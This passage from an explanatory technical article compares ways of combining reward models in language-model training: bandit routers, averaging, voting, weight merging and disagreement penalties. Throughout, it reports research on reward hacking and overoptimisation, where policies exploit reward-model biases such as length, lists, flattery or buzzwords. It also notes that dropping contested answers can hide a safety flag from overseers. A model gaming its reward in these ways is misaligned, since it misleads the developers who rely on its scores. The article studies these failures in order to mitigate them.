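| LASeR | 85.96 | 74.75 | 68.24 | 76.3 |

Zephyr had the highest benchmark score of the four reward models, so a developer choosing by leaderboard would have used it. LASeR beat Zephyr by 1.4 points on average, and beat Qwen1.5, which turned out to be the best of the four, by 1.2. Across five random seeds, LASeR's lead over Zephyr was several times larger than the variation between runs. On general prompts from real users, a GPT-4o judge preferred the LASeR policy's answers to the Zephyr-trained policy's 56 per cent of the time.

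Much of the gain may come simply from using several reward models. Choosing one at random for each batch gave 74.7, more than a point above the average for the four models used alone (73.6) and close to the best of them. The comparison slightly favors random choice, because Nguyen and colleagues trained it for 25 rounds instead of 10 since it took longer to settle.

The bandit learned to choose reward models in line with their strengths on the benchmark. It chose Qwen1.5 for about half of the mathematical prompts and used OLMo and Eurus more for creative writing. When the researchers reused a bandit trained on general prompts for the reasoning tasks, without further updates, the policy averaged 76.2. What the bandit had learned therefore carried over to new tasks, and it may not need to keep learning throughout training.

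### How BayesianRouter uses labelled pairs

LASeR starts with no information about the reward models and must use one model for a whole batch. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) introduces BayesianRouter to address both problems. It first learns about the reward models from labelled data, then chooses one for each preference pair.

They ran four small reward models on 50,402 labelled pairs and recorded which verdicts were right. A small language model turns each pair into a vector h, and each reward model n has its own vector Eₙ. The product h·Eₙ estimates how reliable the model is on that pair. To learn these vectors, Wu and Lu use cases in which one reward model was right and another wrong, and apply the Bradley–Terry formula to the reward models themselves:

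P(model 1 is the one that is right) = sigmoid(h·E₁ − h·E₂).

Pairs on which the reward models agree don't affect this calculation, just as they didn't affect the comparison of A and B. A second part of the training uses all the pairs to predict whether each reward model will be right, which slightly improves the vectors.

While the policy trains, the router keeps a range of plausible vectors for each reward model, centred at first on Eₙ. For every new pair, it uses Thompson sampling, drawing one vector at random from each model's range and choosing the model whose vector gives the highest product. A model with a wide range sometimes gets a high product and is chosen, while one that has clearly done poorly so far rarely is. The chosen model labels the pair, and the policy trains on that label. The router then narrows and shifts that model's range using a signal that depends on the policy's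 training loss, as in LASeR.

Wu and Lu trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with each method. The first three columns of the table show how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting policy's, and the last two show accuracy, all in per cent.

| Method | AlpacaEval-2 | MT-Bench | Chat-Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 67.63 | 54.29 |
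| Mistral-RM (model 0) | 56.02 | 52.50 | 59.60 | 72.78 | 56.00 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B (model 1) | 61.86 | 56.25 | 64.80 | 74.22 | 57.03 |
| GRM-gemma2-2B (model 2) | 59.50 | 53.75 | 63.20 | 73.92 | 56.57 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B (model 3) | 60.37 | 52.50 | 62.00 | 74.53 | 56.28 |
| All four models, by majority | 60.75 | 53.75 | 63.40 | 74.22 | 56.71 |
| Less weight on contested pairs | 61.74 | 56.25 | 63.60 | 74.30 | 56.43 |
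| One at random for each pair | 58.39 | 52.50 | 61.20 | 73.46 | 56.07 |
| LASeR | 60.50 | 51.25 | 62.40 | 74.00 | 56.35 |
| BayesianRouter, no labelled data | 60.99 | 53.75 | 63.20 | 74.37 | 56.64 |
| BayesianRouter, no updates in training | 61.61 | 57.50 | 64.40 | 74.68 | 56.85 |
| BayesianRouter | 63.23 | 58.75 | 66.20 | 75.66 | 57.39 |

BayesianRouter came first in every column, but its leads over the best single model are small. MT-Bench has 80 prompts, so its 2.5-point lead there amounts to two prompts. The leads on Chat-Arena-Hard, GSM8K and MMLU are 7, 15 and 10 questions. The table doesn't include repeated runs, so it's unclear how much of this is chance. Five leads together are better evidence than any one of them, though all five come from the same method and the same four reward models.

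The router runs only one reward model per pair, so it is much faster than a vote, but the developer never finds out which pairs the models would have disagreed on. To use disagreement as a warning, the developer would have to run the other models too, at least on a sample of pairs.

### Does LASeR beat the best single model?

Nguyen and colleagues found that LASeR beat each of its reward models. But Wu and Lu found that LASeR did worse than both model 1 and majority voting in all five columns. The two studies used different reward models and training, and each group tested its own method against its own version of the alternatives.

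Differences between the reward models may explain some of the conflict. Nguyen and colleagues used chat models, scoring each answer by the probability the model gave it, and their two best models were about equally good. Wu and Lu used purpose-built reward models, and model 1 was the best or nearly the best at everything, so there was less to gain from using the others. They also report that LASeR's type of bandit often settled on one reward model after a few batches. If it settles on the wrong one, the policy trains on worse feedback from then on.

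How batches are formed could also matter. For their general prompts, Nguyen and colleagues put only one kind of prompt in each batch, such as coding or creative writing. This makes it much easier to find one reward model that suits the whole batch, but a developer with unsorted prompts would not have this advantage.

A bandit may not beat a well-chosen single reward model. Bandits look more promising when the candidates have different strengths and none is clearly best overall.

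### What happens on unfamiliar data

Wu and Lu also tested how often the router, trained only on labelled data, picked a reward model with the correct verdict. On 1,723 new pairs from one of its training datasets, it did so 90.31 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 81.43 per cent of the time. The router's lead nearly disappeared on 2,939 pairs from RewardBench 2, which it was not trained on. It was right on 87.92 per cent of them, compared with 87.65 per cent for model 1, a difference of 8 pairs.

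The breakdown by domain shows what the router missed:

| Domain | Router | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.85% | 84.33% (model 1) |
| Precise instructions | 65.60% | 70.92% (model 3) |
| Mathematics | 86.83% | 90.05% (model 3) |
| Safety | 96.20% | 97.60% (model 2) |
| Keeping to the topic | 92.07% | 95.73% (model 1) |

Using the best single model for each domain would have given about 89.6 per cent overall, better than the router. That figure is biased upwards because the test labels were used to choose the model for each of the five domains. Still, it suggests that the router had not learned from its 50,402 pairs which model to use in each domain.

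All these accuracies look higher than they would in practice. Wu and Lu removed every pair that all four reward models got wrong, because no router could get those right. Removing them is reasonable for comparing routers, but it leaves the errors the models share out of the results.

### What the training loss rewards

Both bandits learn from the policy's own training loss, which measures how easily the policy learns a verdict and not whether the verdict is right. For one preference pair, the DPO loss is

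loss = −log sigmoid(βh),

where h is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one, and β is a constant. At the start h is 0, so the loss is 0.69 whichever answer the reward model prefers.

Suppose two reward models disagree about a short correct answer and a long wrong one, β is 1, and the policy learns to write at length more easily than it learns to be correct. Training on the wrong preference raises h to 0.5 and lowers the loss to 0.47, while training on the right one raises h only to 0.1 and lowers the loss to 0.64. The bandit therefore gives a higher reward for choosing the reward model that preferred the wrong answer. A reward model with a simple, consistent bias could keep receiving high rewards throughout training, and the policy would become steadily better at exploiting that bias.

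Nguyen and colleagues argue that the loss is still informative. The policy has already learned from good examples, so it tends to give better answers a higher probability, and verdicts that fit this tendency should be easier to learn. Their measurements on RewardBench support this only weakly. The policy gave the better answer a higher probability in most cases, but the differences were centred near zero. They also warn that the bandit may wrongly favour a reward model built from the same language model as the policy.

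LASeR also tests a version in which the bandit's reward depends on correctness instead of training loss. The reward is higher when the preferred answer is correct and the rejected one is not. Average accuracy was 73.9 per cent, compared with 76.3 per cent for the version that used training loss. This surprising result counts against the objection. One possible reason for the lower accuracy is that the correctness reward is zero whenever both answers are correct or both are wrong, so it often gives the bandit nothing to learn from. The result shows that training loss can be a useful reward for the bandit, at least for reasoning tasks, but not that it measures correctness.

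Wu and Lu tested this more directly by replaying the 2,939 labelled pairs from RewardBench 2 as if the policy had just written them. Since they knew the right verdict for each pair, they could count how often each method chose a reward model that judged the pair correctly.

| Method | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| One at random for each pair | 84.48% |
| LASeR | 85.54% |
| BayesianRouter, no labelled data | 85.68% |
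| Best single model | 87.65% |
| BayesianRouter, no updates in training | 87.92% |
| BayesianRouter | 88.23% |

The two methods that learned only from training loss did about a point better than random choice and about two points worse than the best single model. Using labelled data alone did better than either method, and adding the loss-based updates to it gained another 0.31 points, or 9 pairs. So most of BayesianRouter's advantage comes from the labels, and the loss seems to do little harm when the router starts from good information. The router's settings also limit the harm by making it change its initial estimates slowly.

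Some of the weakness comes from comparing losses on different pairs, which vary in difficulty. Wu and Lu tried running all four reward models on each pair and crediting the chosen one if its loss was no higher than the average. This raised correct verdicts from 85.68 to 87.72 per cent without any labelled data. But a preference pair has only two possible verdicts, and the policy always leans towards the one with the lower loss. The router therefore credits reward models for agreeing with the policy. That worked in the replay because the policy's leanings were right often enough. If the policy had started to lean towards flattery, the same rule would have favoured reward models that score flattery highly.

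The replay cannot show whether this would happen, because its answers come from a benchmark and not from a policy trained for many steps to raise its reward. A developer could find out by having people label some contested pairs from the policy's current answers and rewarding the router according to those labels. With two candidate models and five kinds of prompt, 190 contested pairs of each kind would take 950 labels. That would be enough to detect a model that is right on 60 per cent of the contested pairs of a given kind, and the developer could then choose a model for each kind without a bandit.

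## Averaging and voting

A developer can combine all the reward models instead of choosing one. They can average the models' scores, take a majority vote, or average the models' weights to make a single new model.

### How a mean and a vote can pick different answers

Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol a child can take. Answer A is neatly laid out but gives too high a dose, while answer B is plain and correct. Three reward models, already on a common scale, score the two answers:

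| Reward model | Score for A | Score for B | Margin | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | A |
| 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −3 | B |
| Combined | −0.17 | 0.17 | −0.33 | A, by 2 to 1 |

The mean picks B and the vote picks A. Here the mean is right, because only model 3 reacts to the dose and its strong preference outweighs two mild ones. But the same scores could come from a pair in which A is correct and model 3 heavily penalises tables, and then the vote would be right. A mean lets one model with an extreme score decide the result. A vote prevents that, but it discards how strong each preference is.

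The mean also depends on the models' scales. If model 3's scores were a third as large, its margin would be −1 and the mean would favour A, while the vote would stay the same. Averaging the predicted probabilities is a compromise between the mean and the vote, since probabilities stay between 0 and 1. With the original scores, the three models put A's chance of being preferred at 73, 73 and 5 per cent, which average 50.3 per cent, or almost even.

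### What a vote needs

An odd number of voters cannot tie between two options. With an even number, the developer needs a tie-breaking rule, and *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) breaks ties at random. With more than two options, an odd number of voters can still tie, as when five votes split 2–2–1. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), which uses language models to judge the behaviour of AI agents, a panel of five tied on 17 of 243 samples.

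In best-of-n, majority votes on pairs of answers may not produce a winner. Suppose one model ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three models rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. Mean scores give a ranking unless there is an exact tie, so averaging is more practical for best-of-n.

The classic argument for voting is that a group of fairly good judges can be very accurate together. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a version in which the accuracy of the vote approaches 100 per cent as the committee grows, provided that each model is right more than half the time. This holds if the models' errors are independent. Three independent models that are each right 70 per cent of the time would reach 78 per cent by voting, and fifteen would reach 95 per cent, but real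 models share too many errors to come close to that.

### What Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023

Eisenstein and colleagues tested averaging on reward models of 220 million to 3 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They used three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that stay consistent with the article. Each committee had five reward models. In some committees, all five started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. In others, each came from a different pretraining run.

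The 25 largest models for Reddit summaries were about equally accurate on held-out pairs (71.4 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points), but their scores diverged when researchers used them to pick the best of 64 summaries. By its own scores, a model's pick was on average 2.21 points better than an ordinary summary. The improvement was 1.96 points by the scores of models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 by those of models with different pretraining, about a quarter less than by the model's own scores.

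Averaging recovered some of this loss. The table shows how often a larger reward model rated the chosen answer above an ordinary answer from the same policy.

| Used to choose the answer | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One model (average of all) | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean of five, same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Mean of five, different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

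The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the committees, so it may share some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used Google's PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data, as a judge. It rated single models worst on both tasks. It rated the committees with different pretraining higher than the other committees for summaries, but its ratings of the two kinds did not differ significantly for assistant replies.

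In reinforcement learning, committees reduced overoptimisation but did not prevent it. With the smallest reward models, weakening the drift penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the quality of the Reddit summaries from −0.46 to −1.78 for single models and from −0.34 to −0.82 for committees with different pretraining.

Some faults appeared whichever committee member was used for training. About 8 per cent of the assistant replies in the preference data were lists, and the share was similar for preferred and rejected replies. After reinforcement learning, about half of the replies were lists, both when policies were trained with the whole committee and when they were trained with any of three of its five members. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter news summaries with fewer numbers, which gave them fewer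 chances to make errors.

Later experiments confirm both the benefit and the limit of averaging. Zhang and colleagues tested more efficient committees and found that the mean of three reward models consistently beat a single one, in both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Several groups have since measured how many errors models share. More importantly, the baseline for judging a committee has changed. Eisenstein and colleagues compared theirs with its average member, which was reasonable because the members were nearly equal. A developer with a mixed set of public models would compare the committee with the best one.

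### Averaging the weights instead of the scores

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid the extra compute of running a whole committee by merging the models before use:

1. Start from one pretrained language model with one scoring layer.
2. Fine-tune several copies on the same preference pairs, varying the order of the data and settings such as the learning rate.
3. Average the copies' weights, position by position. If a weight is 0.30 in one copy and 0.34 in another, the merged model gets 0.32.

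Averaging the copies' weights produces a single reward model that takes no more memory or compute to run than any one copy. The copies need a shared starting point because a weight in a given position must serve roughly the same function in each. Two networks trained from scratch can learn the same task with their internal units arranged differently, and averaging their weights would produce a useless model. Ramé and colleagues add some variety by starting the copies from different checkpoints of one earlier training run, but all the copies must still share the same pretraining. A developer therefore can't average the weights of the committees that did best in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, because the members of those committees didn't share the same pretraining.

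When copies of a reward model are similar, averaging their weights gives nearly the same result as averaging their scores. Ramé and colleagues found that the two methods had almost identical accuracy on 92,000 pairs of new summaries. When they swapped a quarter of the training labels, the model with averaged weights reproduced fewer of the false labels than the averaged scores did and was more accurate on new summaries.

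They explain this with a simplified model. If a share p of the copies learn some feature, averaging the copies' scores gives that feature a weight of p, while averaging their weights gives it p². Under weight averaging, a feature that 90 per cent of copies learn gets a weight of 0.81, and one that 20 per cent learn gets 0.04. Weight averaging therefore suppresses quirks of individual copies, including memorised labels. But if every copy learns to reward length, p and p² are both 1, so weight averaging does not reduce that bias.

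A policy trained with the merged model beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4 per cent of comparisons. The same language model labelled the training data and judged the comparisons, so the result shows that merging improved the policy by that model's standards, which may differ from people's preferences. Merging more copies delayed overoptimisation but did not stop it, and the peak was no higher with ten copies than with six. Ramé and colleagues tested score averaging with only two models because of the compute required. Merging two models did better than averaging the scores of two, so the advantage of merging doesn't come only from using more copies.

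*Merge and Guide* (2025) supports the claim that merging approximates averaging. Merging and averaging its value models, which estimate reward while a language model is writing, gave closely matching results. *UMM-RM* (2025) merges components inside one reward model and reports less overoptimisation, but warns that merging can add bias even as it reduces variance.

### Five judges, 31 panels and six rules

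In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab compared six rules for combining scores. They tested all 31 possible panels from a pool of five judges, from single judges to the full five. This matters because comparing one judge with one committee can't separate the effect of panel size from the effect of which judges are on the panel.

The task was to choose among 32 answers to each of 320 school maths problems. The researchers set the rules up on some of the problems and tested them on 120 others. For the full panel, the results were:

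| Rule | Problems with a correct answer chosen, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| CARE, which tries to remove shared biases | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Minimum score | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| More weight to judges with smaller, less correlated errors | 13 |

No rule clearly beat the plain mean on the quality of the chosen answers. The best three solved one more problem than the mean, which could easily be chance. The best single judge solved three fewer, and even that difference could be chance.

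Averaged over all panels of a given size, committees of five judges chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 5.8). They also overstated the quality of the chosen answer by less, and this effect was much clearer. A committee may therefore improve the accuracy of the reported score more than it improves the answer.

The policy in this test was very weak, with only 3 per cent of its answers correct, and a perfect judge could have solved 44 of the 120 problems. Results might differ for a stronger policy or for open-ended prompts. For now, a developer who wants to choose better answers has little reason to use anything more complicated than a plain mean.

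### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Voting can also be less accurate than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of them, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 per cent. Three other models also beat the vote.

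The models' average accuracy was 74.6 per cent. The vote was almost 10 points more accurate than that and 6 points less accurate than the best model, so voting would have helped only someone who didn't know which model was best.

Manrique and colleagues blame shared errors. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, and the researchers conclude that the models collectively have the knowledge to answer but that no rule can recover the answers without labels. The 98.4 per cent figure is weak evidence of that knowledge, because fifteen models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7 per cent of the time.

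Unequal accuracy probably matters too. The weakest model was right on only 57.7 per cent of the questions, and its vote counted as much as Gemini's. Even with independent errors, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time loses by voting with two that are right 65 per cent of the time, because the vote is right only 83 per cent of the time. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* shows that the best weight for each vote, if errors are independent, is

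weight = log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the model's accuracy. This gives 2.20 to the strong model and 0.62 to each of the weak ones. The weak models can't outvote the strong one even together, so the best way to combine these three is to ignore two of them.

Weighting the models better can recover much of the lost accuracy, even without labels. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), an equal vote of nine models was right 63.0 per cent of the time, twelve points below the best model. Averaging each model's distribution over possible answers, instead of counting one vote each, raised accuracy to 71.4 per cent. Weighting the models by estimated reliability raised it to 76.9 per cent, slightly above the best model. Manrique and colleagues tested only the equal vote, so their result doesn't rule out a similar gain on Colombian law.

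These studies used general language models to answer questions, and reward models may behave differently. But Wu and Lu also found that training a policy on the vote of four reward models worked no better than training it on the best of the four.

### When combining beats choosing

Combining reward models works best when they are about equally good and make different mistakes. For example, three models might vote with independent errors, where the best is right 90 per cent of the time and the other two are as accurate as each other. The vote then beats the best model only if the other two are each right more than 75 per cent of the time. Shared errors usually raise that threshold.

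There is a similar condition for the mean. Suppose the weaker of two models has typical errors k times as large as the other's, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their scores gives smaller errors than using the better model alone if

k² + 2ρk < 3.

If two reward models have uncorrelated errors, a simple average of their scores is more accurate than the better model alone as long as the weaker model's errors are less than 73 per cent larger. That limit falls to 30 per cent at a correlation of 0.5 and to 5 per cent at 0.9. A developer with one clearly better reward model should usually use it alone. Averaging makes more sense when several models are close in accuracy, or when there aren't enough labels to tell which is best.

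Averaging a strong judge with a weaker one can give a worse result than using the strong judge alone. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy to answer medical questions, using language models as judges to grade each answer against a list of criteria. On a medical benchmark, the policy scored 0.296 when trained with one judge, 0.338 with another, and 0.307 with the mean of the two.

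### Keeping a record of the disagreement

A mean or a vote reduces the committee's scores to one result. Suppose three models give one pair margins of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and another pair margins of 3, 3 and −4.5. Both means are 0.5. Someone who sees only the means can't tell that one model scored the losing response much higher in the second pair, which is the pair a person should check.

Keeping the individual scores takes little storage, about 160 kilobytes per training step for five scores on each of 8,192 answers. With weight averaging, the merged model never produces separate scores, so to get individual scores the developer has to keep the original copies and run them on a sample of the answers. With six copies and a sample of 1 per cent, this adds about 6 per cent to the compute needed for scoring.

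Liu and colleagues show that the disagreement can also be useful in training. Their policy wrote eight answers to each prompt and learned from how each compared with the group's average score. When two judges' ratings of an answer differed by more than 30 per cent of the scale, they replaced its score with the group average, so that the policy learned nothing from it. This affected about 5 per cent of answers and raised the policy's score from 0.307 to 0.347, slightly above the result for the better judge. With a different pair of judges, and more weight on the more confident one, the same change raised the score from 0.330 to 0.364.

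These gains may be overstated. The researchers chose the 30 per cent threshold using 1,000 prompts from the same benchmark on which they report the results, and the scores depended heavily on that choice. On those prompts, the first pair of judges scored 0.314 without dropping any answers and 0.330 with the chosen threshold, but only 0.301 at 25 per cent and 0.273 at 35 per cent. On science questions, where they chose the threshold on separate data, the lead over the best single judge was not statistically significant (0.412 to 0.406).

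Liu and colleagues point out that dropping contested answers also poses a risk for oversight, because one judge may have correctly flagged a safety problem that the other missed. The policy then gets no penalty for that answer, and unless the developer saves it with both ratings, nobody will know it was flagged.

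## Penalising disagreement while training the policy

Liu, Harrington and colleagues dropped answers from training when judges disagreed about them. A more common approach is to keep those answers but lower their reward, so that the policy gains little from answers that only some of the reward models score highly. Researchers call this conservative optimisation, or pessimism.

The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience. Suppose a delivery robot learns from recordings in which no robot ever crossed a frozen pond. Its estimate of how well crossing would go is a guess. The robot always picks the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick actions it has overestimated, and it will cross the pond if that guess is too high. It can't correct the estimate by trying the crossing during training, so it should distrust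 estimates that are far from its data. Conservative Q-learning, a well-known method, lowers the estimated value of actions outside the data. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, criticises it for being equally pessimistic everywhere. Other methods train several models and subtract more from the estimated value where the models disagree. Coste and colleagues took their variance penalty from work of this kind.

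Training a language model against a reward model raises the same problem. The policy can write new answers, but people usually finish labelling before training starts, so nobody corrects the reward model's scores for those answers.

### Rules for lowering a contested score

The simplest rule gives each answer the lowest score that any committee member gives it:

reward = min(r₁, r₂, …, r_k).

An answer then gets a high reward only if every member scores it highly. A second rule starts from the mean score m and subtracts a multiple w of the variance s²:

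reward = m − w × s².

A lower confidence bound subtracts a multiple c of the uncertainty u instead:

reward = m − c × u.

Here u can be the committee's standard deviation s, or an estimate from a single model. In this example, three reward models on a common scale score two answers:

| Rule | Answer A: 9, 9, 1 | Answer B: 6, 6, 5 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 9 | 6 | A |
| Mean | 6.33 | 5.67 | A |
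| Lowest score | 1 | 5 | B |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 4.91 | 5.64 | B |
| Mean − 1 × standard deviation | 2.56 | 5.20 | B |

The variance is 14.2 for A and 0.2 for B, so B wins when w is above about 0.05. This threshold depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten would multiply the variances by a hundred and lower the threshold to about 0.005.

The baseline used to centre each model's scores has to come from a larger set of answers to the prompt than just these two. If the developer centred the scores on A and B alone, A would get (1.5, 1.5, −2) and B would get (−1.5, −1.5, 2). Both would have the same variance, so the variance penalty could never change the winner.

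Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are all versions of one formula:

reward = −λ × log(average of e^(−r/λ)).

They derive it by imagining an opponent who can give more weight to the members with low scores, but who pays a price for moving away from equal weights. The number λ sets the price. When it is very high, the opponent leaves the weights alone and the result is the mean. When it is close to zero, the opponent puts all the weight on the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula becomes

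reward = m − s² / (2λ),

which is the variance penalty with w = 1/(2λ).

With λ = 1, the full formula gives answer A a reward of 2.10. The bell-curve version gives −0.78, which is lower than any of the three scores, and Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of the members could justify it. They still recommend the bell-curve version for small committees, because the full formula depends on finer features of the distribution that can't be estimated from a few scores. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71 per cent.

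For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set λ equal to the weight of the drift penalty, though they allow other choices. That makes the disagreement penalty very large when the drift penalty is small. Coste and colleagues used a drift penalty of 0.01, which would imply w = 50, but in a reinforcement-learning test they used w = 0.1. The theory therefore explains the penalty's form better than its size.

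### What Coste and colleagues found in 2023

Coste and colleagues were the first to test these rules on language models. They followed the method of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, using a reward model of 7 billion parameters in place of human annotators. This model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers trained five much smaller reward models on the labels. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25 per cent of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between annotators.

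In best-of-n, using a committee raised the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent over the average single reward model, and by up to about 75 per cent with the flipped labels. The plain mean gave similar gains, but with flipped labels it eventually led to overoptimisation, while the minimum and the variance penalty did not.

Overoptimisation was harder to stop in reinforcement learning, where the two cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it without a drift penalty. A penalty of 0.01 was enough to stop it, with no notable loss of quality. A policy trained on a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced quality a lot. Caution about answers on which the reward models disagreed therefore let the policy move further from its starting point before overoptimisation set in.

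The researchers also tracked how much the committee disagreed about the policy's answers. With flipped labels, the variance grew to about 2.5 times its initial value when they trained on the mean, but only to about 1.2 times when they used the variance penalty. Most reasonable values of w worked well, and committees of four and five did about equally well.

The experiment was favourable to committees in one respect, because it flipped labels at random, whereas human labellers can share biases. If most labellers prefer confident answers, every reward model will learn that preference, and the committee won't disagree about it. The gold model also defined what counted as quality, so its mistakes couldn't show up in the results.

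Later results are less favourable to the cautious rules. Hahami and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that the minimum can do worse than the mean when the committee is small or its members are too alike. They attribute this to the minimum ignoring every score but one. In Afrin and Shihab's best-of-32 test, neither the minimum nor the variance penalty chose clearly better answers than the mean, and both overestimated the chosen answer's quality by more than the mean did. That test involved no policy training, so it doesn't contradict the reinforcement-learning results of Coste and colleagues, but it gives no reason to prefer the cautious rules in best-of-n.

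### Limiting how far the policy can move

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, leave the scores alone and change the drift penalty instead. They limit

average of s² × log(new probability / starting probability),

where s² is the variance of the committee's scores for the answer. If the variance is 4 for one answer and 1 for another, the same change in probability uses up four times as much of the allowance for the first. The policy therefore keeps writing contested answers about as often as it did at the start. With a variance penalty on the score, it would write them less often.

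Banerjee and Gopalan prove, for a simpler measure of drift, that their method is no more likely than an ordinary drift limit to leave the policy worse than it started. The proof assumes that each score equals the true quality plus independent noise that averages to zero, which excludes shared errors. It also sets the limits so that their method can't move the policy further in any direction than the ordinary limit can, so some of the safety comes from moving the policy less.

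Banerjee and Gopalan simulated 1,000 possible answers with known true rewards. When the variances ranged from 3 to 100, the cautious and ordinary policies had the same average reward (4.64), but the standard deviation was 0.04 for the cautious policy and 0.13 for the ordinary one. When the variances ranged only from 70 to 100, the standard deviations were 0.12 and 0.14. So the method helps mainly when the committee is much more certain about some answers than about others. They also report that the results of training a language model with a committee of reward models matched their theory.

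All these rules require every member's score for every answer the policy writes, so developers have a reason to use a committee whose members share frozen layers, as Banerjee and Gopalan did, because it takes less compute. But such members will also tend to share errors, so the committee may apply a smaller penalty to answers its members overrate.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

Several papers from 2026 reduce the influence of an uncertain reward instead of subtracting a penalty. Singha divides the estimated value of an action by a number that grows with uncertainty:

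score = m / (1 + λ × U),

where λ sets the strength of the discount and U combines the disagreement between the agent's own value estimates with the disagreement between simulated human annotators.

Singha tested this on small grids in which an agent is meant to reach a goal worth 10 points but can collect 4 points each time it visits a "trap" square. On the largest grid, an ordinary agent visited traps about 4,290 times in its last 100 episodes. The discounted agent visited them 274 times, 93.6 per cent fewer, and its average reward was 1.2, compared with 166 for the ordinary agent. Singha describes the low reward as intended, because the agent no longer collects points from traps. But the discounted agent still made 2.7 trap visits per episode, worth about 11 points, so an average reward of 1.2 suggests that it seldom reached the goal.

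Division also causes a problem when scores are negative, because a larger divisor raises them. Suppose two answers both have a mean score of −4, and the divisor is 1 for the answer the reward models agree on and 2 for the one they disagree on. The contested answer then gets the better score, −2. Singha proves that the rule behaves as intended only for positive values. Reward models often give negative scores, and adding a constant to make them positive can change which answer scores highest.

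Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, address a problem with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the training signal for each answer is

(score − group average) / group standard deviation.

One answer with a wildly inflated score can distort the training signal for the whole group. In the paper's example, the prompt asks for a brief tip. A good short answer scores 8, a long one full of buzzwords scores 20, and the four answers average 9. The short answer then gets a signal of −0.15, so the policy learns to avoid it, while the long one gets +1.66.

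Their reward model predicts a range for each reward as well as a single value, and a wide range counts as noise. They multiply each answer's signal by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of the answer).

If the signal variance is 9, an answer with a noise variance of 1 keeps 90 per cent of its signal, and one with a noise variance of 81 keeps 10 per cent. As in Banerjee and Gopalan's method, the policy learns little from an uncertain answer in either direction.

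Pan and colleagues tested how well the method predicts rewards on the half of the answers it was most certain about. It explained 54.3 per cent of the variance on one dataset, compared with 52.7 per cent for the best alternatives, and led by 2.4 and 3.0 points on two others. The abstract also mentions less reward hacking, but the experiments don't train a policy, which they leave to future work. The result might not carry over to policy training, because the predicted range reflects how much rewards varied for similar answers in the training data, which is closer to label noise than to model uncertainty. An exploit unlike anything in the data could still get a narrow range and a high score.

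Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure unfamiliarity more directly. They train a small network to predict a reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers from the policy. The network's prediction error is large for unusual answers, and they subtract a multiple of it from the reward model's score. They use the resulting lower confidence bound for best-of-n with Llama-3.2-3B, training the network on school maths problems (GSM8K). The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

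| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500, harder maths | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard, mixed reasoning | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model's score and picking the most typical answer worked best. This is strong evidence against that reward model but weaker evidence for combining scores with a penalty. Formatting may also explain some of the gain. In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000 and the penalty moved it down to 996th, but that answer had also ignored the required format.

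None of these 2026 papers trains a current large model with and without a disagreement penalty and compares the policies. The closest test is the medical experiment by Liu, Harrington and colleagues, in which dropping contested answers helped at one threshold and hurt at others. The case for penalising disagreement in reinforcement learning still depends mostly on results from the small models of 2023.

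### How the penalty can favour shared errors

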